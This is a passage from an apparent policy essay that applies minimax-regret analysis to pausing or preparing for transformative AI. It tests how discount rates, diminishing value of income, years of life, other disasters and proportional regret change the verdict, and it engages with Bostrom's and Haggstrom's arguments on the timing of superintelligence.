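Discounting gives less weight to a loss the later it comes. Most of the loss from an endless pause comes late, so a discount rate of 3% a year cuts it from 690 to about 180. Discounting also reduces the harm from the catastrophe, which is in the future too. If the catastrophe would come in twenty years, the same rate cuts its harm by about 45% and lowers the switching value from 285 to about 150, so the loss from an endless pause is still too large. The pause becomes acceptable only if the catastrophe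 would come within about 14 years.

### A dollar in a poorer world

An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to

1/y^η

where y is income and η measures how quickly the value falls. If η is 1, doubling somebody's income halves the value of another dollar. If η is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. Suppose incomes in the benign scenario rise to ten times those in a century without transformative AI. A dollar wasted in the poorer world then matters ten times as much if η is 1, and a hundred times as much if η is 2.

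In the matrix, diminishing value weakens the case against heavy preparation. A delay in the benign scenario keeps people from becoming much richer, and the extra income counts for less because they would already have been well off. If a pause delays a tenfold rise in income by ten years, the loss is 90 years of today's output at market value. With η at 1, it is equivalent to about 23 years.

When the matrix included the benign scenario, heavy preparation had a regret of 300 in that scenario, and moderate preparation was the minimax-regret choice, with a largest regret of 285. Scaling the 300 down in the same proportion gives about 77. Heavy preparation then becomes the minimax-regret choice unless its regret in the benign scenario is above 285.

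Diminishing value also makes a catastrophe worse, because the survivors are poorer than people in either of the other futures. Suppose the unprepared world's loss of 1,000 comes from incomes falling by half for twenty years. With η at 1, that is as bad as a loss of about 1,390 made up of small sacrifices. If incomes instead fall by nine-tenths for about eleven years, the equivalent loss is 2,560. Assuming that preparation shortens the collapse without making it shallower, the switching value rises from 285 to about 400 in the first case and 750 in the second. The loss from the endless pause stays at about 690, because with η at 1 a loss of 1% is equally bad at any income. That loss is therefore still too large to justify if the catastrophe halves incomes, but acceptable if it cuts them by nine-tenths.

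The argument about a poorer world has more force for safety budgets. Transformative AI might make people rich for some years before it causes a catastrophe, so they could pay for safety more easily than people in a century of ordinary AI. In the earlier spending formula, with L at 1,000 and k at 1, let w be the extra weight on a dollar spent in the scenario without transformative AI. The regret there is wx instead of x, and the best budget x solves

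1,000·exp(−x) + x − 7.9 = wx

where 7.9 is the lowest loss anyone could achieve if the danger were real. A five-fold weight fits a dangerous world that is five times richer if η is 1, or a little over twice as rich if η is 2.

| Weight on the cost | Budget, % of one year's output | Harm that gets through if the danger is real | Budget if money is as scarce in the dangerous scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
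| 1 | 4.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 23 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 61 | 2.3 |

Even a twenty-fold weight cuts the budget by less than half. In the last column, the weight applies to the cost of safety in both futures, which lowers the budget further. If the harm is also weighted five-fold or twenty-fold to match, all the losses rise in proportion and the budget returns to 4.8.

Richer societies should also be willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites work by Robert Hall and Charles Jones on why health spending rises with income. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, but another year of life remains valuable. A safety budget suited to a world made rich by AI could therefore be too large for a world that AI doesn't transform.

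### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about superintelligence, measures the stakes in years of life and counts only people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everybody with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

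(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, but people would die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the initial chance of catastrophe, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Launching after t years gives the average person

(1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀·exp(−rt))/m₁

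expected years of life. The first term covers the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, it is a little over nine years.

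Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the two waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the first wait falls to zero and the second to 6.7 years. Bostrom then assumes that people value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries, which lengthens the waits to 1.1 and 8.4 years.

The case for speed depends on the extra 1,360 years of life expectancy that superintelligence is assumed to bring. If a launch were certain to be safe, each year of delay would reduce the average person's life expectancy by about 34 years. In the no-transformative-AI scenario, nobody can launch superintelligence, so a pause can't take those years away. If ordinary AI instead raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 41, a year's delay would mean a loss of about nine days under Bostrom's formula.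 The highest risk worth taking would also fall from 97% to about 2.4%, or to zero if AI improved neither the length nor the quality of life.

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of general intelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and more time to reach most of the world. But he allows that specialised AI, or medical research without it, might eventually slow ageing, and thinks this more plausible if artificial general intelligence is still decades away. A century without transformative AI would leave time for such advances, so the medical loss from a long pause could be substantial.

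His model also exaggerates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. Most people have decades to live before their risk of death becomes high. At the actual death rate, the average person would lose about ten years of life expectancy from a year's delay to a safe launch, instead of 34.

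### Putting years of life in the matrix

Jones values a middle-aged American's remaining life at about 180 years of average consumption. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life. Suppose that this ratio holds worldwide, that newer ordinary models would add one year to everybody's life, and that a five-year pause would delay this gain by five years. About 3.8% of people would die during the delay and miss the extra year. The average loss would be two weeks of life per person, worth about 17% of one year's output. This raises the cost of a five-year pause from 6% to 23% of a year's output if the economy recovers, or from 90% to 107% if the gap lasts.

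An endless pause would take the extra year from everyone alive today, a loss worth 450% of one year's output. That alone exceeds the switching value of 285%, and adding the lost output brings the total to 1,140%. But the same valuation makes extinction far worse than the matrix assumes. If everyone's remaining life is worth 180 years of output, extinction is a loss of 18,000%. The matrix's figure of 1,000% corresponds to the death of about one person in eighteen. If the unprepared world faces extinction and the two kinds of preparation prevent the same shares of harm as before, the switching value rises to about 5,350%, which is more than the total loss from even an endless pause.

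Some people would give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. In a world of ordinary AI, the people who die during a pause are also mostly old or ill. If their losses counted three times as much, the medical loss from a five-year pause would rise from 17 to 51, still too little to change the recommendation.

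The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. He also thinks the model ignores what people want, since hardly anyone would accept a high risk of death in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He says a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

Critics made similar points in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. Another participant defended the approach, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

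Whether future people are counted affects the regret price mainly by changing the size of the loss in the dangerous scenario. Counting them increases the loss from an endless pause, because they too would live without the newer models. But it usually increases the loss from extinction by much more, because they would never live at all.

### Could a pause let another catastrophe happen?

Lost output and delayed medicine don't make a five-year pause very expensive. But a critic could argue that ordinary AI, or the money spent on AI safety, would have prevented some other disaster. Better models might detect a new virus early, speed up vaccine production or help governments avoid a nuclear war. One way a pause could backfire, according to Bostrom, is by prolonging the world's exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced. If a pause is the reason a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity,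 the regret price rises from a few percent of output to close to the total loss from the pandemic.

The answer depends heavily on whether the planner averages this possibility into the scenario or lists it as a separate future. Suppose the other disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, the same as the AI catastrophe in the matrix. If a five-year pause with a full recovery raises the chance of that disaster by one percentage point, the average loss rises from 6 to 16. If the planner lists a separate future in which the disaster happens only because of the pause, the regret in that future is 1,006, and a planner using minimax regret would reject the pause however unlikely that future is.

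Supporters of the pause could add the opposite future, in which a newer model helps someone cause the disaster and the pause would have prevented it. If moderate preparation gives no protection in that case, the largest regrets become 994 for light preparation, 996 for moderate and 1,006 for heavy. Minimax regret would then favor light preparation, even though the three figures differ by only about 1%. Bostrom himself thinks that systems close to general intelligence could make the world more dangerous by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or raising the risk of a major war.

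Averaging seems the better method here, since people know something about how often pandemics and wars occur. It also shows the weak point in the critic's argument. For the loss from a five-year pause to rise from 6 to 285, the pause would have to increase the chance of the other disaster by about 28 percentage points. That is impossible if the total chance of such a disaster this century is below 28%, even if newer models would have removed the whole risk. Valuing the other disaster as extinction doesn't help the argument much if the AI catastrophe is valued the same way, because the required increase is then about 30 points.

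Smaller reductions in risk would still be worth a lot. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and newer models would cut it by a tenth, an endless pause raises the chance of extinction by 2100 by about 0.7 percentage points. If extinction is valued as a loss of 18,000% of a year's output, that added risk is equivalent to losing roughly 125% of a year's output, more than the lasting gap from a five-year pause. But nobody knows whether ordinary AI would cut the risk by a tenth, leave it unchanged or increase it.

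The same doubt applies to money. A safety budget of 1% of world output could pay for an enormous amount of pandemic prevention, but taxpayers would probably spend most of it on other things if governments didn't collect it. If a government can afford both programmes, its failure to fund pandemic prevention isn't a cost of preparing for AI. The case for counting it as a cost is stronger when the two programmes compete for something scarce, such as experienced biologists or the attention of senior officials.

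Long stagnation fits more easily into the earlier calculation. If newer models would add a full percentage point to annual growth in an otherwise stagnant economy, a five-year pause with a lasting gap would cost about 360% of a year's output, which is above the switching value. A full point is well above 0.65, the highest estimate used earlier. Stagnation could also increase other risks. Bostrom describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity can already build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth shortens that period, so a pause that slowed growth could prolong it.

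### How much worse is a permanent loss?

People who disagree about pausing AI often agree that never building advanced AI would be terrible. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* discusses an interview in which Bostrom said that growing fear could lead to a permanent ban, although he thought this unlikely. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, had written that the institute's leaders would regard never building artificial general intelligence as the worst catastrophe in history. The essay describes that outcome as tragic, but far less tragic than human extinction.

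They all discuss a technology that humanity could build, so their judgements don't carry over to the no-transformative-AI scenario. In that scenario, if a pause reduced growth by 0.25 points a year, it would have to last about 48 years before its accumulated cost reached 285, assuming that nothing is lost after it ends.

Bostrom explains how a temporary pause might become permanent. People tend to put off an unpleasant step when the moment comes, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. Officials could likewise postpone the end of a pause each time the date arrived. The danger is greatest under a strictly enforced global ban, because no country would still be developing AI. It is smallest when the leading company pauses alone, since that pause ends once a competitor catches up.

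How much this matters depends on whether the planner averages across possible futures. If a five-year pause either becomes permanent or ends in a full recovery, its average loss reaches 285 when the chance of permanence is about 41%. But if the planner lists a future in which no government ever lifts the pause, minimax regret uses the full loss of 690.

Some people think a permanent loss deserves extra weight because later generations can't repair it. If the harm from the AI catastrophe is irreversible and counts at least 2.4 times as much for that reason, the switching value rises above 690 and even an endless pause becomes acceptable. Giving the same extra weight to the loss from an endless pause cancels most of this effect.

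### Measuring regret in proportion

A loss of 90 might matter more in a world that produces little than in one that produces a lot. Proportional regret accounts for this by dividing the regret in each future by the best total the world could have achieved in that future. Suppose the world without transformative AI produces 74 years' worth of today's output by 2100, or 7,400% of today's annual output. Suppose also that in the dangerous scenario, transformative AI lets a well-prepared world produce five times as much, or 37,000%.

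Proportional regret is about 1.2% (90/7,400) for a five-year pause with a lasting gap and about 0.8% (285/37,000) for moderate preparation in the dangerous scenario. Moderate preparation is therefore the better choice on this measure, although its absolute regret of 285 is far above the pause's 90. The switching value falls to 57, but it returns to 285 if the dangerous world would be no richer than the other one.

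A disadvantage of proportional regret is that planners have to estimate amounts their decisions don't affect. Anderson and Zachary consider an electricity planner who doesn't know whether British homes will switch to hydrogen heating. If they do, the hydrogen network will cost the same however much generating capacity the planner builds, so its cost cancels out when the planner subtracts one option's cost from another's. With proportional regret, the planner then divides by a total that includes the network's cost, so that cost still affects the result. An AI planner would similarly have to estimate the entire wealth of each future, including the parts that no policy affects.

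Anderson and Zachary also describe a version of regret that compares each option with the average option in that future instead of the best one. This would suit officials who expect others to judge them against the average result. In the original matrix with two futures, heavy preparation does worse than average if transformative AI never comes. Moderate preparation beats the average in both futures and becomes the recommended strategy. The switching value falls from 285 to 2, low enough to rule out even a five-year pause with a full recovery. Heavy preparation still prevents much more harm when the danger is real, but under this rule that advantage can't make up for a small loss in the other future.

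### Which valuations change the verdict?

The table compares the prices of the three pauses with the switching value under each valuation, all as percentages of one year's world output. A pause is too expensive if its price is above the switching value.

| Valuation | Five years, economy recovers | Five years, gap lasts | Pause never ends | Switching value | Change from market output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
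| Market output | 6 | 90 | 690 | 285 | – |
| Output grows 2% a year, danger in 20 years | 7 | 210 | 1,900 | 430 | None |
| 3% discount rate, danger in 20 years | 5 | 35 | 180 | 150 | None |
| Diminishing value of income, catastrophe halves incomes | 6 | 90 | 690 | 400 | None |
| Diminishing value of income, catastrophe takes nine-tenths | 6 | 90 | 690 | 750 | Endless pause acceptable |
| Years of life included, danger is extinction | 23 | 107 | 1,140 | 5,350 | Endless pause acceptable |
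| Pause adds 5 points to the chance of another disaster | 56 | 140 | 740 | 285 | None |
| Other disaster listed as a separate future | 1,006 | 1,090 | 1,690 | 285 | All three too expensive |
| Irreversible harm counts three times | 6 | 90 | 690 | 880 | Endless pause acceptable |
| Proportional regret, dangerous world five times richer | 6 | 90 | 690 | 57 | Lasting gap too expensive |
| Regret measured against the average option | 6 | 90 | 690 | 2 | All three too expensive |

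These switching values assume that the loss from the pause exceeds the matrix's original 15 only if transformative AI never comes. If the full loss also occurs in the dangerous scenario, most of the switching values fall by about half. The endless pause then becomes unacceptable again in two of the three rows where it was acceptable. It remains acceptable only where the danger is extinction and the planner counts years of life.
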